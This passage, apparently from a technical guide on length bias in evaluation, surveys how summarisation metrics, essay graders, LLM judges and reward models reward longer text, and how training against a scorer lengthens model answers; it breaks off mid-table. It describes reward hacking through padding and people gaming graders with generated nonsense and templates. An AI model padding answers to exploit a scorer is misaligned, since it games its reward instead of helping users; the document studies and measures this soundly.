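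The sign of the shuffled effect is more reliable than its share of the total, so the difference between the original and shuffled figures only approximately measures how much of the rise was deserved. For an F1 score, extra words help when their match rate is above half the current score, and shuffling lowers both the match rate and the score. On the Reddit posts, chrF rose with length slightly more after shuffling than before. If the rise were simply the sum of a length part and a quality part, this would mean that longer summaries were worse. Guo and Vosoughi also acknowledge that unidentified factors may affect the original scores.

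They also tested whether removing the length effect made metrics agree better with human judgements. They ranked 14 summarisation models by human ratings of coherence on 100 examples and compared that ranking with each metric's. Dividing by the random system's score, as Sun and colleagues had done, worsened the agreement for 5 of the 14 metrics. Their own correction worsened it for only one, but they chose its strength on the same data. The best setting removed only a quarter of the estimated length effect, which fits the view that longer summaries' higher scores are partly justified. Coherence is a narrow standard, since a summary can be coherent and leave out most of the article.

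### Comparing a trained scorer with length alone

Shuffling works less well for trained scorers, because a good one will detect that a text is unrelated to its source. A simpler test is to compare how well the scorer and a length-only baseline predict human ratings. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) did this for programs that rate a chatbot's reply without a reference answer. Its baselines were the length of the reply, its perplexity (how hard a language model finds it to predict the words), and a simple combination of the two. None of these uses the preceding conversation, so they cannot detect whether a reply makes sense as an answer.

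On TopicalChat, a set of conversations about chosen topics, the combination agreed with human ratings significantly better than any trained scorer did. On PersonaChat, where speakers play assigned characters, a trained scorer called USL-H did best and the combination came close. On DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H. The table gives USL-H's correlations with human ratings and with length.

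| Conversations | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| TopicalChat | 0.318 | 0.359 |
| DailyDialog | 0.094 | −0.208 |

USL-H scores therefore tracked length at least as closely as quality, and on DailyDialog shorter replies tended to get higher scores. A scorer's length bias can change direction between datasets, so evaluators should not assume that a result from one dataset holds for another.

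Length could account for at most about half of USL-H's agreement with people on PersonaChat. USL-H's scores had a correlation of 0.496 with human ratings and 0.506 with length. If length accounted for all of the agreement, 0.496 would equal 0.506 multiplied by the correlation between length and human ratings, which would have to be about 0.98. That correlation was below 0.496, since no baseline agreed with people better than USL-H did. By this calculation, length could account for at most 0.25 of the 0.496. The rest could come from skill at judging replies, or from other surface features such as perplexity.

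A tie with the baseline still means that the scorer's correlation with human ratings, the usual evidence for a new metric, would look the same if the scorer had no ability to follow a conversation. Researchers then need different evidence. Durmus and colleagues define a spurious correlate as a feature that correlates with human ratings in the evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. By their definition, a scorer relies on that feature if, in the test set, its scores still correlate with the feature but no longer with human ratings. Correlations from a single dataset can therefore suggest that a scorer relies on such a feature, but they cannot confirm it.

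Durmus and colleagues tested whether copying could explain the performance of scorers that check whether a summary is faithful to its article. They measured copying by the average length of the passages taken from the article. One trained scorer, DAE, had a correlation of 0.76 with copying but only 0.38 with human ratings of faithfulness. Across all pairs of 16 summarisers, DAE picked the more faithful one 80 per cent of the time, while choosing by copying alone was right 81 per cent of the time. Among the systems that were faithful without copying much, DAE's accuracy fell to 38 per cent, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that its overall accuracy depended largely on differences in copying between the systems.

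The same method works for length. The evaluator sorts texts into bands of similar length and tests the scorer within each band. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for its new detector and an external judge, both programs that detect hallucinations, or statements the source does not support. Its main measure is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen pair of cases correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. Across the four quarters of the length range, the new detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 and the judge between 0.894 and 0.968. The new detector led in every quarter, so a difference in how the programs treat long and short texts cannot account for its lead. The longest tenth had only 31 cases, too few to settle which program was better there. The check mattered because the proportion of hallucinated statements differed between bands, so a program that only counted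 words would have done somewhat better than guessing.

The length-only baseline sometimes does well because the labels themselves depend on length. Many tests of hallucination detectors label an answer false if its ROUGE F1 against a reference answer is below 0.3. If the reference is the single word "Paris" and a correct answer of n words includes it, F1 is 2/(n + 1). This falls below 0.3 once the answer has six words, so "The capital of France is Paris" would count as a hallucination. F1 tends to favour longer text in summarisation, where references are long, but with references this short it gives nearly every complete sentence a low score.

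*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared hallucination detectors with simple statistics such as the mean and spread of answer lengths. With ROUGE used to label the answers, these statistics matched or beat more complex detectors, including one that samples several answers and measures how far their meanings differ. The paper then replaced the ROUGE labels with those of an LLM judge. On one set of search questions, the score of a detector called eRank fell from 0.925 to 0.678 on the same ranking measure. Three people also rated each of 200 answers, and only 40 per cent of those labelled as hallucinations using ROUGE were wrong. That sample deliberately included many cases where the ROUGE and LLM labels differed, so ROUGE's usual error rate is probably lower. The drop in the detectors' scores does not depend on that sample, and it suggests that some of the reported progress was in predicting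 length.

### What an essay grader adds beyond length

This problem has its longest history in automated essay scoring. In the 1960s, Ellis Page built a grader from 30 features that a computer could count, and fitted their weights to the marks that at least four experts gave to each of 276 school essays. Word count received the largest weight, according to Blood's *Automated Essay Scoring*. The grader's scores correlated at 0.71 with the experts' marks, and on new essays Page could not distinguish its agreement with human raters from the raters' agreement with each other.

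A grader's agreement with human raters is weak evidence that it measures quality. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006), who both worked at e-rater's developer, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), report a common finding that a grader which considers only length can agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other. They comment, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." They also point out that because human raters are inconsistent, no grader's agreement with a single human mark can rise much above a certain level. Length alone gets close to that level, so a better grader can agree only slightly more.

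A more informative question is how much a grader improves the prediction of human marks once length is already in the calculation. Let h be the correlation between the grader's scores and human marks, g the correlation between the grader's scores and length, and l the correlation between length and human marks. Length alone explains a share l² of the variation in human marks. Adding the grader's scores raises this share by

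(h − gl)² / (1 − g²).

Suppose that text length has a correlation of 0.60 with human marks, and that two graders each have a correlation of 0.62 with those marks. If the first grader's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with length, they explain less than 3 per cent of the variance in human marks on top of what length explains. If the second grader's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with length, they explain about 17 per cent more. The two graders would look equally good in a report that gave only the figure of 0.62.

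Chodorow and Burstein's *Beyond Essay Length* (2004) tested how much of the variation in human marks the automated grader e-rater could explain beyond what length predicts, using essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). A 1999 version explained little more than length did. A 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. The paper also examined whether length explained differences in marks between native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. Even with length controlled for, human readers and the 2001 version showed the same pattern of differences between the groups.

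The third version, which Attali and Burstein describe, shows how hard it is to remove length from a grader's features. Long essays contain more errors, so e-rater divides the number of errors by the number of words. Because many essays have no errors of a given type, it first adds one to each count. An error-free essay of 200 words then has a rate of 1 in 200 and an error-free essay of 500 words has a rate of 1 in 500, so the longer one looks more accurate. E-rater's organisation feature depends on how many expected elements the essay contains, such as a thesis and main points. Its development feature is the average length of those elements. The number of elements multiplied by their average length is roughly the length of the essay. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT and a long-standing critic of automated scoring, cites later work by ETS researchers who found that they could replace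 both features with the word count.

Human marks are an imperfect standard for this test, because the raters may be responding to length too. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, raters gave each essay an overall mark and separate marks for six qualities. The marks correlated highly with one another, and the researchers attributed most of this to the effect of length on all of them. An automated grader that is less influenced by length than the raters are may therefore appear to add less than it really does. Attali and Burstein recommend also checking a grader against other evidence, such as the same student's marks on a different topic. This helps with careless marking but may not remove the effect of length, because a student who writes at length on one topic probably does so on the next.

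How much length explains also depends on the conditions of writing. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compiles results from several sources, including College Board reports and his own students. Length accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in marks for essays written in 25 minutes, about 20 per cent with an hour allowed, and 10 per cent or less with 72 hours. For untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7 per cent. The tests differed in more than the time allowed, so time may not be the whole cause. It is a plausible one, though, because a fluent writer can write much more than a struggling one in 25 minutes, while almost everyone can fill the space in three days. A grader trained on short timed essays could therefore learn to rely on length in a way that has little justification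 for other writing.

None of these correlations can show what happens when someone writes for the grader. Testing that requires texts with the right surface features and nothing else. In 2014, Perelman and three students built the BABEL generator to produce such texts. Given up to three keywords, it writes grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words, such as "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life". In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 of these essays to the paid practice site for the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a graduate school admissions test, where e-rater marked them on a scale of 1 to 6. The generator normally writes about 500 words, so he produced the longer essays by mixing the paragraphs of two. Every essay scored at least 4, and 16 received the top mark. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, close to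 the site's limit of 1,000.

This shows that e-rater could give its highest mark to meaningless text. It is weaker evidence about length, because the essays also had long, rare words and varied sentences, which raise the score. A cleaner test would keep the style of nonsense the same and change only the number of words.

ETS researchers responded by building a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated more than 100,000 nonsense essays and confirmed that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They then trained a classifier to separate these from real essays with similar e-rater scores, and it made no mistakes on more than 41,000 test essays. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real examinations, and human raters had given all but one of those the lowest mark or judged them impossible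 to score. In high-stakes tests, a flagged essay would go to a human rater. ETS received a patent on the method in December 2023.

The detector succeeds because the generator's vocabulary is unlike any student's, so its perfect record is little evidence of how e-rater responds to length. Perelman objects that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't arise, since candidates can't run the generator in an exam room. But they can memorise impressive words and pad their paragraphs, and he expects the detector to miss that. Cahill and colleagues concede that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to detect. A newer version of e-rater marked the generated essays somewhat lower on most of the tasks, but still much higher than they deserved.

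Real candidates have since found a more practical method, which is to memorise templates, essays made of fixed, wordy sentences with a few gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a countermeasure for the Pearson Test of English. The classifier's features include the number and percentage of words that match neither a known template nor the question, so memorised text doesn't count as the candidate's own. On 106 test responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none. Its detection rate rose sharply with each new release, then fell as candidates switched to other templates. The advice in online videos is increasingly that a template alone will not earn a high score and that candidates need to answer the question.

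## Testing a learned judge with texts that differ only in length

Correlations can suggest that a scorer relies on length, but they cannot confirm it. An evaluator can test an LLM judge or a reward model more directly by changing only the length of a text and seeing whether the verdict changes. Another language model can write the altered texts cheaply, but it is hard to change a text's length without changing anything else.

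### Building the pairs

An expansion pair is an answer and a longer rewrite with the same content. An unbiased judge should declare a tie between them. To make a pair, the evaluator asks a language model to lengthen a short answer without adding facts, then checks both versions against the list of points in the length policy. If the rewrite makes a listed point that the original missed, or contains a new error, the evaluator should discard the pair. The formatting should also stay the same, since a rewrite with new bullet points would test the effect of formatting as well as length.

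The bias score is

b = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter).

Ties count towards neither probability. A judge that picks the longer text in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10 and calls 10 ties has a bias of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4.

A score of zero could come from a judge that recognises equal content or from one that guesses. To tell them apart, the evaluator adds truncation pairs, each made up of a full answer and a copy with part of it deleted. The longer text in these pairs is more complete, so a competent judge should choose it.

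| How the judge decides | Bias on expansion pairs | Accuracy on truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer text | +1 | 100% |
| Always picks the shorter text | −1 | 0% |
| Guesses | about 0 | about 50% |
| Compares content, ignores length | 0 | 100% |
| Compares content, penalises padding | below 0 | 100% |

Truncation pairs alone cannot reveal a preference for length, because a judge that always picks the longer text gets them all right. A negative bias on expansion pairs, meaning a preference for the shorter text, is correct if the length policy deducts marks beyond a certain length and the expanded text exceeds it.

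Each pair also needs a verdict in both orders. Suppose a judge always picks whichever text comes first, and the longer text comes first in 34 of 50 pairs. The formula then gives 34/50 − 16/50 = +0.36, which looks like a strong length bias. Averaging over both orders gives zero. Repeating the test in the same order doesn't correct this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that the verdicts of a small model, Qwen 3 8B, were almost perfectly repeatable (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet about 69 per cent of them favoured the same position.

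### Five judges on 50 expansion pairs

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used this design to test five LLM judges. The 50 expansion pairs came from ten questions each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions, which averaged 64 and 178 words. For the 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut answers averaging 485 words to about 182, always at the end of a sentence.

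The verdict counts and intervals in this table are calculations from the published scores, assuming no ties.

| Judge | Bias | Longer–shorter verdicts | Approximate 95% interval | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 36–14 | 0.19 to 0.69 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 35–15 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 31–19 | −0.03 to 0.51 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 24–26 | −0.32 to 0.24 | 96% |
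| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 22–28 | −0.40 to 0.16 | 100% |

The intervals come from the standard error of b. Each verdict adds +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. With n pairs and a share t of ties, the standard error is

√((1 − t − b²) / n).

For Llama, with no ties, this is √(0.806/50), or about 0.13, and the interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side of +0.44.

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore clearly favoured the longer text, while the scores of GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. If half its verdicts were ties, its standard error would fall to 0.09 and its interval would exclude zero. In another of Soumik's tests, it declared ties in only 4 per cent of ordinary comparisons, though it may have done so more often when the content was the same.

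Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but the evidence for this is weak. Even if 24 per cent of its verdicts were ties, as in ordinary comparisons, the interval for its bias would run from −0.36 to 0.12, which includes zero. The evidence that judges differ is stronger. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is about three times its standard error, even if one treats their verdicts as independent. An evaluator needs about 385 pairs to measure a small bias to within 0.1 either way.

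The scores are harder to interpret because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion came out shorter than the original answer. Soumik kept these pairs and treated whichever text was actually longer as the long version, so b still measures a preference for length. But the shorter text may have lost some content, and a judge would then be right to prefer the longer one.

The longer text came first in 34 pairs, and the judges saw each pair in only one order. Soumik found almost no position bias (0.04 at most), but measured it with two identical texts, where a tie is the obvious verdict. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 62.5 per cent of its verdicts on ordinary answers to one position. If it favoured the first text that strongly here, the uneven order would account for about 0.09 of its +0.24.

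The truncation test was easy because the complete answer always came first and a judge can often detect when a text stops mid-explanation. A harder version would remove one required point, such as a drug warning, from the middle of an answer and edit the surrounding text to hide the gap.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the bias. Its abstract reports the mixed pattern in the table, but one of the main claims at the start of its results is that every model had a negative bias on expansion pairs. That claim is probably left over from an earlier version. Soumik explains that the original analysis confused the position of a text with its length. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by measuring the length of both texts in every pair, instead of assuming that the one labelled "expanded" is longer.

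A bias score also applies only to the prompt used in the test. When Soumik had GPT-4o reason step by step, its bias rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

### Formatting compared with length

Soumik ran a similar test for style bias, using 50 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders. A positive score means that a judge preferred markdown.

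| Judge | Style bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Style bias is much larger than length bias for both Gemini models and Claude. Soumik concludes that this is true of every model, but Llama's two scores are about equal and both of GPT-4o's are small. Claude's results are perhaps the most useful to an evaluator because they show that a judge can pass a length test and still depend heavily on presentation.

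Part of the judges' preference for markdown may be reasonable. Claude chose it every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing, where headings and bullet points rarely help. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers and picked markdown 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five judges picked it 73 to 97 per cent of the time on the same pairs. The two people agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs, so their choices are a rough standard. The expansion pairs had no such human check, and some readers might have found the longer explanations helpful.

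Style bias can easily be mistaken for length bias in ordinary samples, because long answers often have more headings and lists. If a judge rates answers with headings higher, its verdicts will correlate with length even if it would rate a plain long answer and a plain short one equally.

### Why a larger study found almost no length bias

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found almost no length bias in any of them. They used 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions with expert human preferences. They measured bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini.

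| Judge | Bias on expansion pairs | Length–verdict correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Both sets of figures can be right. The score b measures a judge's preference when two texts have equal content and one is far longer, while the correlation measures how well length predicts the verdict across ordinary pairs, most of which also differ in quality. A judge that uses length mainly to break ties will have a high b but a low correlation.

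Suppose that a quarter of the pairs are about equal in quality, and that a judge with a bias of +0.40 picks the longer text in 70 per cent of them. In the other pairs, the longer text is better half the time, and the judge always picks the better text. It then picks the longer text in 55 per cent of all pairs, and the correlation between its verdict and which text is longer is only 0.10. A quarter is realistic, since people judged 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs in Soumik's sample to be ties. The correlation would be even lower if ordinary answers differed too little in length to trigger the bias, or if the longer answers tended to be worse.

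This explains a correlation of about 0.10, but does not easily explain one of 0.001. Since longer answers tend to be better, even an unbiased judge would usually show some positive correlation. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between length and the human verdicts on the same pairs. With 2,391 pairs, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.02. None of the 21 values differs detectably from zero, and as a group they are closer to zero than expected from chance alone, even for judges that rated the same pairs.

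A calculation error could produce figures like these. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. If a program records which position won but keeps the length difference from the original order, the verdicts of a judge that picks the same text both times cancel out, however much it favours length. Readers cannot tell from the published figures whether this happened. An evaluator can check for this error by replacing the judge with a baseline that always picks the longer text, for which the program should report a high correlation.

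Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single rubric and do not claim that length bias has disappeared. They also switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering. Even so, they recommend that evaluators who use standard pairwise rubrics stop giving length bias a prominent place in their checks. That seems premature, since two of their 21 judges clearly favoured longer texts on Soumik's pairs.

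### Reward models can err in either direction

A reward model scores each text separately, so the order of a pair doesn't matter. The evaluator can count how often the longer text gets the higher reward. *One Bias After Another* used a less direct test on school mathematics. For each problem, it had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). It measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

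The wrong solution was the same in both comparisons. In the first column below, the two solutions are about equally long. In the second, the correct one is about 2.6 times as long, so a program that picked the solution with more words would get nearly every problem right.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct (%) | Accuracy, verbose correct (%) | Change in points | Reward–length correlation, RewardBench 2 |
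|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | 0.37 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than guessing when the lengths were similar. Its 83.7 per cent in the second column therefore almost certainly reflects a preference for long text rather than skill at mathematics. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. *One Bias After Another* attributes this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length, which seems to have introduced the opposite bias.

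That explanation is plausible, but the accuracies do not prove it. A fall of 25 points means that in at least a quarter of the problems, the AllenAI model scored the concise solution above the wrong one but did not score the verbose solution above it. In those problems it gave the verbose solution a lower reward than the concise one, but it may not have done so in most problems. The small language model that wrote the verbose versions may also have added mistakes or confusing steps, which would justify a lower reward. Checking the rewrites and then comparing the rewards for the two correct solutions directly would give a proper value for b.

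The last column shows that all five models tended to give higher rewards to longer answers on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, which seems to contradict the accuracies. But these correlations pool answers of different quality to different questions, and some questions may get answers that are both longer and better. *One Bias After Another* also calculated correlations within sets of 64 answers to the same question. The averages ranged from −0.06 to +0.17 on open questions and from −0.02 to +0.30 on mathematics problems. For the AllenAI model, a correlation of 0.37 on RewardBench 2 fell to −0.06 within open questions. Differences between questions therefore probably explain much of the pooled figure. The within-question figure is the relevant one when developers use a reward model to choose among several answers to one question.

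### Length bias and accuracy on long texts

A judge can be inaccurate on long texts without favouring them. If it picks at random whenever both reports exceed 10,000 words, its accuracy on those pairs will be about 50 per cent and its length bias zero. Evaluators therefore need to measure accuracy on long texts separately from length bias.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately LLMs judge long texts by comparing their verdicts with those of experts. The texts were research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. They averaged about 9,250 tokens, compared with 194 for MT-Bench answers. The best combination of judge and instructions agreed with the experts 67 per cent of the time.

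Chen and colleagues then divided the pairs of texts in each of their six datasets into quarters by the average length of the two texts, and tested four strong judges on each quarter. In three datasets, accuracy generally fell as the texts got longer. On one set of research reports it peaked in the second quarter, on the medical reviews it had no clear pattern, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts. Longer texts were therefore not consistently harder to judge. These results don't measure length bias, because the pairs were not sorted by which text was longer.

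One of their examples looks more like a length bias. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction. The answer contained about 12,000 tokens, mostly general material on simulation software, with only a few sentences on the uncertain direction. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues think the answer's breadth and structure misled the judge. The judge may also have lacked the knowledge of chemistry needed to detect what was missing. Rescoring the answer without the general material would help separate these explanations. If the score fell, the judge was giving credit for text that did not address the question.

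An evaluator can test a judge's accuracy on pairs of answers whose length doesn't indicate which one is correct. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the two are similar in style. The average length is also nearly the same, at 562.29 tokens for correct answers and 561.16 for incorrect ones.

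This design stops a judge's length bias from raising its score, though it doesn't remove the bias. Tan and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself, but it would be right only about half the time if the longer answer was correct in half the pairs. Equal average lengths for correct and incorrect answers don't quite guarantee that split, because a few very long wrong answers could balance many correct answers that are slightly longer than their partners. The length-only baseline is therefore still worth running on the individual pairs.

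Judges can do much worse on this kind of test. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3-70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Relying on length or style could have helped it on MT-Bench and not on JudgeBench. However, JudgeBench also requires much harder reasoning, so the fall in rank can't be attributed to length alone.

### Graders that count criteria

Extra words can raise a text's score in at least two ways even when the grader only has to decide whether the text meets each criterion in a rubric. They can cause the grader to make mistakes, and they can match the criteria without helping the reader.

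Occasional grading mistakes can raise the score of a padded answer. In an invented example, a rubric has 20 criteria and an answer meets 8 of them. For each of the other 12, every hundred words carry a 2 per cent chance that the grader wrongly awards the point for something vaguely relevant. At 200 words, the expected number of undeserved points is 12 × (1 − 0.98²), or about 0.5. If padding extends the answer to 1,000 words, the number rises to 12 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 2.2. The expected score therefore rises from 42 to 51 per cent, although the content has not changed. Real graders also overlook criteria that an answer meets, perhaps more often in long texts, which would offset some of the gain.

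Expansion pairs are well suited to finding these mistakes because padding should not change which criteria an answer meets. The evaluator can compare the grader's decisions on each criterion before and after padding, and read the passages behind any new point. Truncation pairs can test whether the grader removes points when the text that earned them is deleted, since the evaluator knows which criteria depended on that text. These comparisons give much more information than a single preference for one answer over another.

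The second route is harder to detect because the grader applies the rubric correctly. If a criterion requires a medical answer to mention appendicitis, an answer that lists every cause of abdominal pain will meet it, though the list may not help the patient. Expansion pairs don't cover this case because the extra statements are new content. The evaluator can instead add true but unhelpful statements to an answer and see whether its score rises. If it does, the rubric needs deductions for irrelevance or criteria that require the answer to commit to a conclusion. The rise in scores with length that Zhao and colleagues found with a clinical rubric could include undeserved points from both routes.

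Adding a rubric does not reliably make a judge more accurate. With a rubric, the average accuracy of the eight judge set-ups that Chen and colleagues tested rose from 55 to 71 per cent on one set of research reports, but fell from 58 to 49 per cent on the content of scientific surveys.

### How the picture has changed since 2023

Studies in 2023 usually found that LLM judges favour long answers. Norman and colleagues report that studies from that period attributed 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in verdicts to such effects. For a single factor, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.63, far above their own maximum of 0.0103. The methods differ too much for these figures to measure a trend, but the newer reward models and the spread among Soumik's judges both suggest that evaluators can no longer assume a preference for length. Some current scorers favour longer answers,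 others have no detectable bias, and a few may penalise length too much.

Practical advice does not yet fully reflect this. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on guidance Google issued in October 2026, which still lists favouring longer answers as a common fault. The guidance recommends checking whether a judge gives the same text the same score on repeated runs, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts using statistics that allow for chance agreement, and combining several judges. It also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing does not affect the mark for accuracy.

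These are sensible precautions, but a judge with a length bias could pass all of them, because a stable bias gives stable scores and human experts or a second judge may share it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3-70B come from different companies, yet both had a bias of at least +0.40, so they would often agree on the longer text because of its length. Testing the judge on a few hundred expansion pairs in both orders would reveal the bias directly. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the judge or its prompt changes, because Soumik tested the five models in the spring of 2025 and their successors may behave differently.

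## Optimising a system against the scorer to see what it learns

The tests so far use existing texts. Training a model against a scorer produces new texts that score well, and the scorer may misjudge these even if it judged the existing ones accurately. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study by Wen and colleagues, who built ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimised language models against each. Accuracy on RewardBench, a static test, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome when the reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. An evaluator can learn more by training a small model against the scorer for a few hundred steps and examining what it writes.

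### How training against a reward works

Reinforcement learning starts from a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes several answers to a question, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage,

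A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that question.

Suppose a model writes four equally good answers of 100, 150, 200 and 250 words, and the scorer adds a bonus of 0.01 for every 50 words. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. They would be the same if the bonus were a hundred times larger, because dividing by the standard deviation, s, removes the scale. Answers usually differ in quality, which weakens the effect, but a slight length bias can still dominate the advantages on questions where the answers are about equally good.

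Most developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/β).

With β = 0.04, the value in the first experiment below, if two answers are equally likely before training and one scores 0.1 higher, it ends up about 12 times as likely as the other. Real training may stop well short of this solution, but the formula shows how a small difference in score can greatly change what a model writes.

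### How much of the reward gain came from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, October 2023) measured how much of the improvement from this kind of training depended on longer answers. Researchers already knew that the training made answers longer, but many dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. The team trained Llama-7B, a small model by current standards, with an older algorithm called PPO and a separate reward model for each of three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

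Average answer length rose during training from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. They calculated the rise in average reward within each bucket, then averaged these rises, weighting each by the number of answers in its bucket. This average is the part of the gain that does not depend on length. The rest comes from answers moving into longer buckets, where rewards are higher.

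In an invented example, short answers have an average reward of 1 and long ones 2. Before training, 20 per cent of answers are long, so the overall average is 1.2. After training, 80 per cent are long and the average reward for each length is 0.05 higher, so the overall average is 1.85. Of the 0.65 gain, 0.05, or about 8 per cent, is independent of length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
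| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share independent of length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2 per cent figure for WebGPT is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few buckets contained answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the average length to 120 tokens. The share independent of length was then 15 per cent on WebGPT, 19 per cent on RLCD and 57 per cent on Stack. They suggest that Stack differs because its answers were already close to the length limit, so the model had to raise its reward in other ways.

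The split measures gains in reward, which may differ from gains in quality. Longer answers may deserve some of their higher reward because they cover more, so the gain from moving between length buckets may not all be bias. But the reward model scored WebGPT answers of a given length barely higher after training.

Not every reward makes answers longer. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, and its scores tended to be lower for longer answers (a correlation of about −0.3). Training against it did not lengthen answers, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless. The answers eventually began to look strange, so the reward model probably had other weaknesses.

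### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

R = 1 − |len/L − 1|.

Here len is the answer's length and L is a target, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens score 0.5. The reward does not depend on the question or on whether the answer is correct.

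The table compares the results with two simpler ways of lengthening answers. One is the same training without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The other uses no training and takes the longest of eight answers from the starting model. Win rates are measured against the starting model's ordinary answers.

| System | WebGPT: tokens, win rate | Stack: tokens, win rate | RLCD: tokens, win rate |
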